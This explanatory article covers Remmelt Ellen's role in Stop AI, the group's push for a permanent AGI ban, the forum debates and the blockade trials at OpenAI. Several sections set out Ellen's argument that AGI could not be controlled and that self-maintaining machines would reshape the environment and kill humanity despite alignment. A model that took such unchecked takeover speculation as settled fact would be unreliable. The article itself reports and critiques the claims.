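# Remmelt Ellen's ties to Stop AI and its protests against OpenAI

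## Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban, and Ellen's argument for it

Remmelt Ellen is a writer and organiser who argues that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe permanently, and that nobody should build it. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. By October 2024 Ellen was calling himself an organiser of Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban AGI permanently. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By late 2025 Ellen was an adviser to the group.

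On his profile at Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Ellen writes that he helped launch the first AI Safety Camp, a part-time research training programme, and now coordinates it with Linda Linsefors. He also co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands, part of a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. His LessWrong profile lists his area at the camp as "Stop/Pause", which covers projects to halt or slow AI. His theoretical views draw heavily on those of Forrest Landry, who wrote a 517-page book of metaphysics and whom Ellen calls "my mentor". Landry holds that there are limits to how far anyone could control AGI, and Ellen has mentioned trying more than ten times to summarise Landry's case.

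### The break with PauseAI

Stop AI came out of PauseAI, a larger, law-abiding movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023. PauseAI asks for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician from Seattle, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller who had protested over climate change and abortion rights, met through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026) in the online magazine UnHerd, the two bonded over civil disobedience. They founded Stop AI in 2024. It grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

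PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, and both sides give this as the reason for the split. Transformer quotes PauseAI as saying that its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter carry out illegal actions. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American organisation PauseAI US, said "I kicked them out" when she spoke to Goldman (2026) for *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

The new group stayed small. The Register, a technology news site, counted four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and severe critic of the movement, repeats that count in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The sign-up page for one demonstration, Stop AI's *Next Protest At OpenAI*, shows 40 people attending. Goldman reports that by April 2026 five co-leaders ran the group and neither Kirchner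 nor Reichstadter was still a member.

### What the group wants banned

For a protest in autumn 2025, Stop AI demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, "close any other company building AGI ..." the development of AGI.

The undated *Stop AI Proposal* calls for governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model, which the group defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. Governments would also disband the companies that make such models and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. A new US agency would protect the public from AI, and its members would already have to believe that controlling AGI is impossible. The group would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but allow some narrow tools.

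Stop AI has set several different technical limits, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The group's early website put the danger at 10²³ FLOP, according to Weiss-Blatt, who credits an online commentator called 1a3orn. A later proposal, which the group has since deleted, set a cap a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP, with life in prison for violations. Tens of models had passed that cap by the time Weiss-Blatt wrote.

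The surviving *Stop AI Proposal* has the same cap of 10²⁵ and no prison clause, but it also recommends a far lower limit of 10¹² FLOP for anything that uses neural networks. The lower limit looks like a mistake, because the group compares it to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, while the limit is a total number of operations. A laptop performs 10¹² operations in seconds, so the limit, read literally, would forbid nearly every neural network in use.

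The wording changed in November 2025, when a public statement by Stop AI sought a "permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. The forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged threat from activist* reproduces the statement. Three months later, Morgan described the goal as a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. The change is probably smaller than it sounds, because Stop AI's protest pages had already defined AGI as AI smarter than all human experts in every technical field, which many people would call superintelligence.

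In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

### Why a ban and not a pause

Other campaigners want a ban that could eventually be lifted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it thinks no one could ever meet that condition. The group argues in its proposal that nobody can have experimental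 evidence that AGI will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) added that because extinction is irrecoverable, the burden of showing "absolute safety" falls on the developers.

The group has also changed its wording here. On an earlier protest page, it called "proof" of lasting safety impossible, and on a later one it said the same of "experimental evidence". The later claim is easier to defend but establishes less. No experiment can show that anything, including a bridge or a vaccine, will stay safe forever, so the standard does not by itself single out AGI. The size of the possible loss does, but how much caution that justifies depends on how likely the loss is. In October 2024, Stop AI put that likelihood at more than 99%.

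### Ellen's route to 99%

In a press release announcing a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, Stop AI stated that AGI had a greater than 99% probability of causing human extinction because nobody could prove, by experiment or mathematics, that it would not. Ellen (2024) commented on the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, published on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He conceded that the group's inference was "a reasoning leap" and set out a longer argument of his own. In the discussion that followed, he defined AGI as machinery autonomous enough to do every job needed to maintain its own existence.

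Ellen argues that nobody can know in advance whether AGI would be safe. No one can test it, because it does not exist yet. No one can prove it safe mathematically either, because a proof would not apply to the real machine without a sound model. Ellen thinks no such model is possible, because AGI would keep changing its own code while its parts and the world acted on each other.

Ellen then considers how the risk grows over time. Engineers know that complex systems fail in unexpected ways once they interact with their surroundings. An AGI that had taken over people's jobs would manage conditions across the whole environment, and its failures would "build up toward lethality at some unknown rate". Ellen writes that over a long enough period, this pushes the risk above 99%.

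Ellen argues that even a very capable machine would miss too many of its own failures, because a control system can correct only the effects it can detect and model. He cites in support a list of impossibility results collected by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The most distinctive part of the case is what Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence. Hardware consists of hard, chemically stable materials, and making and maintaining it takes extreme temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. The parts of an AGI would also vary, because its code would learn from different inputs and its chips would be made by imperfect manufacturing processes. Parts whose effects on their surroundings helped them last and be copied would become more common, as in biological evolution. Over time, the parts together would reshape the environment to suit hardware, and people could not live in it.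 This could happen even if the AGI had no intention of killing anyone. Ellen argues that selection among the parts would change whatever goals the AGI's makers had given it, so even successfully aligning it with human values would not save anyone.

Ellen argues that, because AGI cannot be tested or modelled and failures are likely, no one should build it, as a precaution, unless someone can at least guarantee that the long-term risk is tiny. His separate conclusion that building AGI would lead to extinction also rests on the limits to control and substrate-needs convergence.

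An invented example shows why. If AGI carried a constant 1% chance of causing extinction every year, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, and the cumulative risk would pass 99% after about 459 years. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the yearly risks would add up to less than 2%, and the cumulative risk would level off at about 1.99%. The cumulative risk approaches certainty only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. A long horizon is therefore not enough for Ellen's argument. He also has to show that the danger does not shrink quickly, and his critics pressed him on this point.

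### Factories, independent agents and the charge of crankery

In the LessWrong thread under the post, one commenter asked why failures should build up at all. The commenter pointed out that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet errors do not accumulate until everyone in the building is dead, because people and machines notice and correct them. Ellen replied that factories stay safe partly because they depend on healthy workers and a human economy of suppliers, so a plant that poisoned its surroundings could not keep running. Machinery that maintained itself would be free of that constraint, and only its own control mechanisms would be left to limit failures. This is a fair answer to the comparison and removes one reason to expect the yearly risk to fall, but it does not show that the remaining mechanisms would be too weak.

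The same commenter doubted that the argument from evolution could justify the 99% figure. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument that natural selection would favour harmful AIs, but he also lists ways to counter this pressure, such as constraints on what AIs may do and institutions that reward cooperation. Ellen responded that Hendrycks looks at competition between whole agents, and that selection would also act on the physical components, below the level at which anyone sets incentives.

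Another participant disputed that risk would accumulate, arguing that a capable agent would work to reduce its own failure rate. It could also split into many nearly independent agents, each with a share of the resources, so that the rest could overpower any one that went wrong. In this view, the real danger would be limited to a fairly short early period. Ellen objected that a single network of machines has no stable boundaries between "agents", and that their failures would not be independent if one part could hijack another. The commenter had compared the arrangement to a democracy, which one mad citizen cannot destroy, but Ellen replied that democracies consist of people with similar needs.

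The arithmetic partly supports both sides. If three agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and disaster requires all three to fail at once, independence cuts the yearly risk to one in a million. The cumulative chance of disaster then takes about 4.6 million years to pass 99%, compared with 459 years for a single agent. Disaster still happens eventually because the yearly risk is constant, and the agents would have to keep getting more reliable to avoid it altogether. If failures spread from one agent to the next, as Ellen expects, much of the benefit of having three agents disappears.

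The dispute is therefore about whether some limit stops a machine from improving its own reliability. The commenter asked Ellen to take one theorem from Yampolskiy's list and show how it sets such a limit. Ellen referred him to a model that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, was working on with Landry. In the model, mathematical functions represent the AGI and the system meant to control it. The more thoroughly a function scrambles its inputs (its "hashiness"), the harder it is to keep its outputs within bounds. Ellen acknowledged that the model was not yet in mathematical notation, and the commenter gave up shortly afterwards. Ellen's argument for 99% in that thread rests on a limit that he described but did not derive.

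The harshest criticism in the thread was about the source of the ideas. A commenter wrote that the AI safety community regards the core arguments as crankery, and quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of the material and thought the scientific community would probably say the same. The commenter also complained that Landry gives words such as "proof" and "theorem" his own private meanings and rests his case on metaphysics that outsiders cannot check. Ellen denied ever claiming to have a mathematical proof, and said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" instead. He said that Christiano had misread a conclusion and dismissed the whole project, and that critics should name a false premise or a faulty inference.

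Ellen was right that calling someone a crank doesn't refute their argument. But he also asked why Sandberg would work with a crank, which is the same kind of appeal to reputation he had just rejected. The commenter conceded that a paper by Landry and Sandberg would probably be sound, but expected it to prove something true from premises too strong for the result to be very informative about AI.

### Where Ellen disagreed with the press release

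Much of Ellen's commentary corrects the text he was defending. The group had written that a small number of people could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen thought a small blockade could be a nuisance to OpenAI, but that stopping AI would take many communities restricting its data, labour, uses and hardware. The release also cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. He doubted that most of them felt strongly about it, since answering a poll takes no effort.

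Ellen also distrusted the release's claim that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14–30%. He explained that a colleague had taken the 14% from a large survey by the research group AI Impacts and the 30% from a smaller one, in which people worried about AI were more likely to take part. He thought the two figures did not belong in one range. But he had checked the 14% himself and wrongly accepted it as the median, or middle answer. Oscar Sykes, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the median was 5%. The 14% is the mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls upwards. Ellen admitted the mistake there and on LessWrong, where he added that combining a mean with a median was "even more wrong". The survey question he quoted covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. By July 2025 Stop AI was citing a figure of 19%,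 also from AI Impacts, without saying whether it was a mean or a median.

Readers disliked the release's writing even more than its numbers. In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user titotal told Ellen that the release was badly written and would hurt his cause. Titotal wrote that readers would notice only the "greater than 99%" in bold and red, then find that only a fringe of experts agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. Another user doubted that the public checks what experts think, and noted that climate activists had won attention with claims that go beyond the science. Ellen broadly accepted titotal's criticism. On LessWrong, one commenter who respected the protest asked Stop AI to drop the 99% claim, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it.

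Ellen disagreed with the release most about timing. The release warned that, according to some experts, AGI could arrive that year. Ellen wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him, because AI systems would first have to learn, by slow tinkering, to cope with a world far larger and messier than a board game. That was his view in 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Ellen's argument requires machinery that maintains itself without people, which Brockman was not describing.

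Ellen's timescale was much longer than his colleagues'. When the forum user Vasco Grilo put the chance of human extinction within ten years below one in a million, Ellen replied that he agreed as far as AI was concerned. That estimate is compatible with a long-run risk above 99%, provided the danger rises steeply once self-sufficient machines exist, but it fits poorly with a campaign that presented extinction as an emergency of the next year or two. Stop AI kept the short timelines anyway, repeating on its 2025 protest pages that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AGI that year. Ellen did not object to his colleagues acting on such fears. He wrote in 2024 that anyone who believed the end was that close should stop standing by and help restrict AI, though late in 2025 he publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

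## The blockades of OpenAI and the criminal cases

Stop AI's press release of October 2024 mainly announced a plan. At noon on 21 October, members would sit in front of the entrance gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street in San Francisco, and the police would arrest them. After their release they would block the gate again, repeating this until a court held them in custody to await trial. At the trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

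The trial mattered to Stop AI's members at least as much as the sit-ins. By late 2025 three of them faced charges, and they readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that they were going to court to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of "normal people" had considered whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

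The group expected blockades alone to stop AGI, while Ellen hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to draw public attention. His aim required only publicity and allies, but the group's plan required a handful of people to keep offices and data centres closed. Ellen expected data centres to have private guards ready to act.

### What an acquittal could change

Stop AI wrote that if it won its case with a necessity defence, it might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content". Ellen toned this down, but still wrote that the group would gain the legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI until the company stopped causing increasing harm.

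A forum user called Jason, who had worked as a law clerk in an appeals court, explained in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that a trial court's verdict generally binds no other court. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, usually only from the opinions they choose to publish, and some of them make about 90% of their decisions non-precedential. An acquittal would not reach an appeals court, because the prosecution cannot appeal it and defendants generally cannot appeal a judgment in their own favour. Stop AI would therefore have to lose a trial before it could get a binding ruling that necessity covers blockades.

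Jason added that even a binding precedent would protect the protesters only from criminal conviction. The police or OpenAI could still remove them, since many jurisdictions let a property owner use reasonable force against trespassers. OpenAI could also sue them for damages. An acquittal might still have some informal influence if another judge found the reasoning persuasive or a prosecutor decided that the next case was not worth bringing.

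Ellen replied that he too had doubted that the group could win "a free pass every time", which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in the post. He did not mind the police moving people, which he saw as part of the protest. He had not considered a civil suit, but wrote that Kirchner had no money to pay anyway and that a suit might even be a good opportunity to accuse OpenAI in public. He also believed that the Florida Street gates opened onto the public pavement, in which case the people sitting there would not be on private property.

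They also disagreed about what the authorities would do. Jason thought there was a good chance that the police would keep arresting and releasing the protesters, because that is usually easier than taking them to trial. Ellen said the police were already doing this, but he correctly thought it very unlikely to continue as the blockades went on.

### The blockades of 2024 and 2025

Ellen made that remark on 15 October 2024, so the arrests had begun before the sit-in announced for 21 October. Reichstadter later said the group blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February". He had held similar protests in 2022. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, saying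 in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works".

The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, in the Mission Bay district. Members were already facing charges over protests in 2024. A KQED reporter was there. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors, and invited others to join in. Reichstadter said that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He and others sat down in front of the door. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain can't have kept many people from working.

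According to the prosecution's account in the SF District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* (2026), OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Officers told the group that it was on private property but could continue if it moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. Ellen's point about the pavement did not help the group here, whether or not it applied at Florida Street.

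It is not entirely clear whom the police arrested that day. The prosecutors write only that officers "cited" the protesters. KQED reported that police detained several people, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Other press reports say Kaufmyn was arrested. These accounts are compatible, because police in California can arrest someone for a misdemeanour and release them with a citation to appear in court. Kirchner became the third defendant, but the police may have arrested him on a different day, because the charges against the three related to a series of protests going back to 2024.

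### The Altman subpoena

On 3 November 2025, a member of the protesters' defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The incident made national news. The group wanted to be prosecuted because defendants in a criminal case can ask the court to compel witnesses to appear. Reichstadter said the blockades were the reason Altman would have to testify "that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

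Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed the hearing. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn said she and her lawyers hoped to reissue it, but it is unclear whether they did.

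The trial was due to start on Friday 5 December. On Thursday evening, officers booked Reichstadter into the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He had announced the day before that he would keep protesting against the company. On Friday he was still in jail without bond, and the court had moved the trial to 29 January 2026. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment, and Altman's lawyer declined to comment.

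### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. The trial evidently did not begin on the planned January date, and its actual start date is uncertain. She said the court had given her only a few days' notice. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. Reichstadter spoke at a press conference on the steps of City Hall before Kaufmyn's first day in court, and Kirchner was missing by then. It is unclear what became of the charges against either of them.

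The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge sounds more violent than the events were, because the California penal code section behind it also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave. By the prosecution's own account, the protesters sat in front of a door. The prosecutors' announcement also suggests that Kaufmyn placed the chain herself, but KQED's reporter described Reichstadter doing it. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) is more careful, stating that, according to prosecutors, she "helped chain shut the entrance".

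In a statement, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end", but did not explain how a chained door at a closed office had endangered the public. She also thanked the police for trying to accommodate the protest.

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order. Mishaan also said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the conviction for interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. If so,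 three of the four convictions remain.

Some reports give the sentence as 14 days and others as seven, because each day in jail counted as two. Kaufmyn, by then 69, began serving it on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been in jail in December 2025, so Kaufmyn is at most the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

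### The necessity defence in court

A defendant can present a necessity defence to the jury only if the judge first finds enough evidence to support it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and less if not.

It is unclear how Begert ruled, but there are signs that the jury heard at least some of the case for necessity. According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, Kaufmyn did not really deny what she had done, and the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. Kaufmyn said that after his testimony she was surprised to be found guilty on all four counts. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said. None of this settles how Begert ruled, since the jurors could have heard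 Russell without being instructed that necessity might excuse her.

The plea was difficult from the start because California courts ask, among other things, whether there was an emergency, whether the defendant had an adequate legal alternative, and whether a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary. Ellen had noted in 2024 that climate activists had used the defence with mixed results. He wanted to base it on harms that OpenAI was already causing, and elsewhere in the discussion he listed the use of personal and copyrighted data, job losses among creative workers, disinformation and deepfakes, and damage to the environment. A jury could accept that all these harms were real and still think people should fight them with lawsuits and legislation.

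Kaufmyn relied on a much more serious danger. At a press conference in November 2025, she spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". A trespass would seem trivial to a juror who believed that, but to accept the defence, the juror would also have to believe that chaining the door helped to prevent extinction and that protesting from the pavement a few feet away was not an adequate alternative. Ellen's realism about blockades was a legal weakness here, because if a blockade is only a nuisance to OpenAI, it is hard to argue that it was necessary to save anyone. The group's claim that a few people could easily stop AGI suited the defence much better, but was far less plausible.

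### The argument over disruption

Some of Ellen's readers doubted the approach from the start. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user MaxRa appreciated the group's commitment but thought the blockade might be "a little too soon". MaxRa argued that the public and the press saw no immediate danger from AI and would ridicule the protesters, whereas a blockade after some concrete harm would probably get much better coverage. Ellen replied that Stop AI should put more emphasis on the harm OpenAI was already doing to ordinary people, though he conceded that there had been no single major accident. Another reader expected someone to throw soup at a painting within a year, and complained that such stunts made the cause look ignorant and put off everyone in Silicon Valley.

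One commenter defended disruption with a theory from Roger Hallam, a British activist who co-founded the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In this theory, people who say they support the cause but can't stand the methods have already given the protesters what they need, approval of the cause. Public dislike of the methods also helps, because it selects the few people willing to take risks, who are worth more to the movement than passive supporters. If the authorities ignore the protesters, the movement keeps growing, and if they overreact, public sympathy makes it grow faster. Eventually it is large enough to force changes that elections would not bring about in time.

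The commenter thought Hallam was wrong to treat gradual and disruptive campaigning as opposites. They argued that moderates win the concessions, but radicals determine how much it seems reasonable to ask for. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, draws a similar lesson from the climate movement. She recommends a diversity of tactics, with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for specific measures.

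Ellen argued mainly from precedent, citing Just Stop Oil and the Children's March, a 1963 civil rights protest in Alabama. He said he preferred tactics that had worked before to "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". When another commenter asked how Stop AI's own actions were supposed to produce results, Ellen said that he and Kirchner were too busy to write up an explanation. That explanation was the most important part of the argument, because the Children's March worked for a movement that already had mass support, while Stop AI had a few dozen supporters at most.

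So far, the group's experience does not fit Hallam's theory well. Gazetteer SF, the only news outlet at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, counted about 20 Stop AI members there. About 20 protesters also came to the press conference after her sentencing. The Register had earlier counted about the same number of members, so there is little sign of growth. The authorities did not obviously overreact either. The police offered the protesters a place on the pavement, and the judge sent Kaufmyn to jail for a week.

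The protests got attention, as Ellen had hoped. The subpoena made national news, and newspapers abroad covered Kaufmyn's time in jail. But much of the coverage focused on the spectacle of a chief executive ambushed on stage or a retired teacher behind bars. It is hard to tell whether the coverage persuaded anyone that AI should be banned.

Kaufmyn's own justification depends less on results. She asked people what they would do if they believed, as she did, that extinction could be one to three years away. The question is uncomfortable for others who say they believe something similar. In December 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old protester, was then on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, which makes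 the AI system Claude. Reichstadter had held a hunger strike there in 2025 to demand a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He stopped after 30 days without a reply, when he said his body "was beginning to shut down".

Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had begun to shift their focus from company executives to politicians before the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. They demonstrated outside City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She particularly hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party.

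## What Ellen did for Stop AI, and what is known about money

Ellen supported the blockades from a distance, by writing, advising and asking other people for money. He was not one of the three people charged over them, and no known account places him at a blockade.

### Organiser, then adviser

A week before the planned sit-in, Ellen posted *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, in which he wrote "as an organiser" and called Kirchner and Reichstadter "my co-organisers". He then spent days answering comments on two forums, usually writing as "we". For example, he told readers that Stop AI was nonviolent and that it refused to work with any activist who had other plans.

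Several of his answers suggest that he was far from San Francisco. He wondered whether a civil suit would be a risk to "our organisers in the US". He had only an "impression" of where the gates at Florida Street stood, and invited Kirchner to correct him. He named Kirchner and Reichstadter, not himself, as the people willing to be arrested repeatedly. His day-to-day work for the group is less clear, but he evidently helped with publicity. He checked a figure in the press release and asked for someone with media experience to review future drafts.

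In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund that winter, Ellen listed Stop AI among the projects he was "kickstarting" to slow down AI. He also said that one founder of Stop AI, whom he didn't name, had taken part in the camp. If he meant Kirchner or Reichstadter, Ellen may have met him through the camp, but that is a guess.

By December 2025 Ellen's title had changed, and The Atlantic described him as an adviser to Stop AI who lived in Hong Kong. He had spoken with Kirchner often over two years but had never met him in person. Their contact would therefore have begun around the end of 2023, before Stop AI existed. In early 2024 Kirchner was still organising protests under the name "No AGI", according to a statement from PauseAI US in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged threat from activist*.

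Ellen also described himself "as an advisor" that month, writing that there had been "frictions in coordination" and that he and "the organisers on the ground" had pushed back on some things. That implies he was regularly involved in the group's decisions, though not that he controlled them. In October 2025 the members had elected a leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko.

Ellen does not seem to have explained publicly when or why he stopped calling himself an organiser. The change may not mean much, because he was already working remotely in 2024 while others held sit-ins and went to jail. "Adviser" is arguably the more accurate word for what he was doing then. Or he may have stepped back as the group found more people in the Bay Area.

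It is also unclear whether Ellen still advises Stop AI. In mid-2026, his LessWrong profile (username Remmelt) listed only his job at AI Safety Camp. This is weak evidence that he had left, because his Effective Altruism Forum profile didn't mention Stop AI in spring 2025 either, only months after he told donors that he was helping to get it going.

Ellen kept promoting the founders' protests. In September 2025, he posted about Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic on the day he learned of it or soon after, under a title that called Reichstadter "one guy concerned about AI risk". One reader worried the strike might encourage others to harm themselves. Ellen thought this was a fair concern, but he was glad someone cared enough to make a sacrifice. He described Reichstadter as an experienced activist who would probably stop before his health was in real danger.

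### Asking donors to support Stop AI

Ellen also asked people to give money to the group. He posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under his first name. On 21 October 2024, the day set for the sit-in, he listed eight organisations there that donors could support if they wanted to restrict AI companies (Remmelt, 2024, *Remmelt's Quick takes*). He put Stop AI second, after PauseAI, and wrote that it "is barricading OpenAI". The others included a podcast about AI risk, the legal nonprofit Foxglove, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI ethics, and two groups lobbying in the European Union against the scraping of data to train large models.

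He wrote that he had worked with staff at every organisation on the list, and offered to tell donors privately what each was doing. He did not say how much Stop AI needed, what it would spend the money on or who would receive it.

In spring 2025 Ellen made a similar appeal. He thought investors might soon abandon AI companies, and that campaigners should be ready to take advantage. He argued that groups opposing AI needed money to pay members for their time, and that donors who waited until that happened would be too late. He named Stop AI and PauseAI as examples of groups worried about extinction. He also wanted donors to give without conditions, because he thought many opponents of AI distrusted the AI safety community for its ties to wealthy people in technology and would suspect it of trying to buy influence over them.

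There is no evidence of how much money, if any, reached Stop AI this way. Ellen had some success raising money for campaigns against AI other than Stop AI. He helped arrange $50,000 for an award-winning film-maker to start work on a "horror documentary" about the technology, though he later wrote that a solid film would need at least $1 million.

In 2023, before Stop AI existed, Ellen sought money on Manifund to prepare lawsuits against AI companies. A sceptical reader asked why lawsuits would cause less conflict than a friendlier approach to the companies, and said they would much rather fund him to do something like lead a protest march. Ellen answered that "suing companies is business as usual" and that lawsuits deal with specific harms, not ideological differences.

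### No record of a payment

Ellen's role in seeking donations for Stop AI is well documented, but there is no public record of him paying the group anything, either from his own money or from money others had given him.

Ellen's accounts at Manifund are the best place to look, because the site publishes transactions. He keeps an account there for personal donations, separate from the camp's money. He has used it for one gift, of $50, towards stipends for PauseAI's volunteers, saying at the time that he trusted Joep Meindertsma and a few of the other organisers. He could still have sent Stop AI money by bank transfer, or paid for something like a website or a bullhorn. But he has written that he does not have a high income, and the organisers budgeted $30,500 for his salary for the eleventh camp, so large personal gifts seem unlikely.

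The other account holds donations to AI Safety Camp. Adding up the transactions published by late 2026 gives the following totals.

| Money in Ellen's account for the camp | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Donations to the 10th edition | $68,463 |
| Donations to the 11th edition | $45,185 |
| Donations to the 12th edition | $40,290 |
| Withdrawals | $140,917 |
| Balance | $13,021 |

The donations total $153,938, which is exactly the withdrawals plus the balance. All the money that came in was therefore for the camp, and no transaction is labeled Stop AI.

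Manifund does not publish what Ellen did with the money he withdrew, but he reported spending a total of $189,000 on the tenth edition, including money from other sources. Of this, $110,000 went to salaries for three organisers, $76,000 to stipends for participants and project leaders, and $3,000 to software and reimbursements. He listed no payment to another organisation.

Donors to AI Safety Camp could have supported Stop AI indirectly by paying for Ellen's time. In the appeal for the eleventh edition, he and his co-organiser Robert Kralisch said that if they raised only $15,000, they would not run a full camp, but would live on a "basic income" of $18,000 each and help with ten projects in their own fields. Ellen mentioned Stop AI there as something he was already kickstarting, so donations under that plan would have partly funded one of its organisers. The appeal eventually raised enough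 for a full edition, and the plan was not needed. His camp salary may still have made it easier for him to volunteer for Stop AI, as any part-time job might.

The largest sum connected with Ellen is $305,000, which he reported as the total in grants for his project with Anders Sandberg on whether AGI can be controlled. Elsewhere in the same appeal, he listed two grants that add up to this sum, $170,000 and $135,000, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's survival. They were for a research project that began at the seventh AI Safety Camp. Stop AI's members would have welcomed a proof that AGI is uncontrollable, but nothing suggests that any of the money went to them.

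A bet that Ellen made in May 2025 is even weaker evidence. He stood to win $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and to lose $5,000 if it did not. He intended to give any winnings to "an exceptional movement builder" who would organise communities against weakened AI companies (Ellen and Abramovitch, 2025, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). He did not name this person, and he later put his own chance of winning at about one in eight.

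Stop AI had its own funds. In its November 2025 statement, the group wrote that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the money. So someone other than Kirchner could control it by then. The group's account of the dispute does not mention Ellen. The group did not say how much money it had or where the money came from.

### The effect on AI Safety Camp

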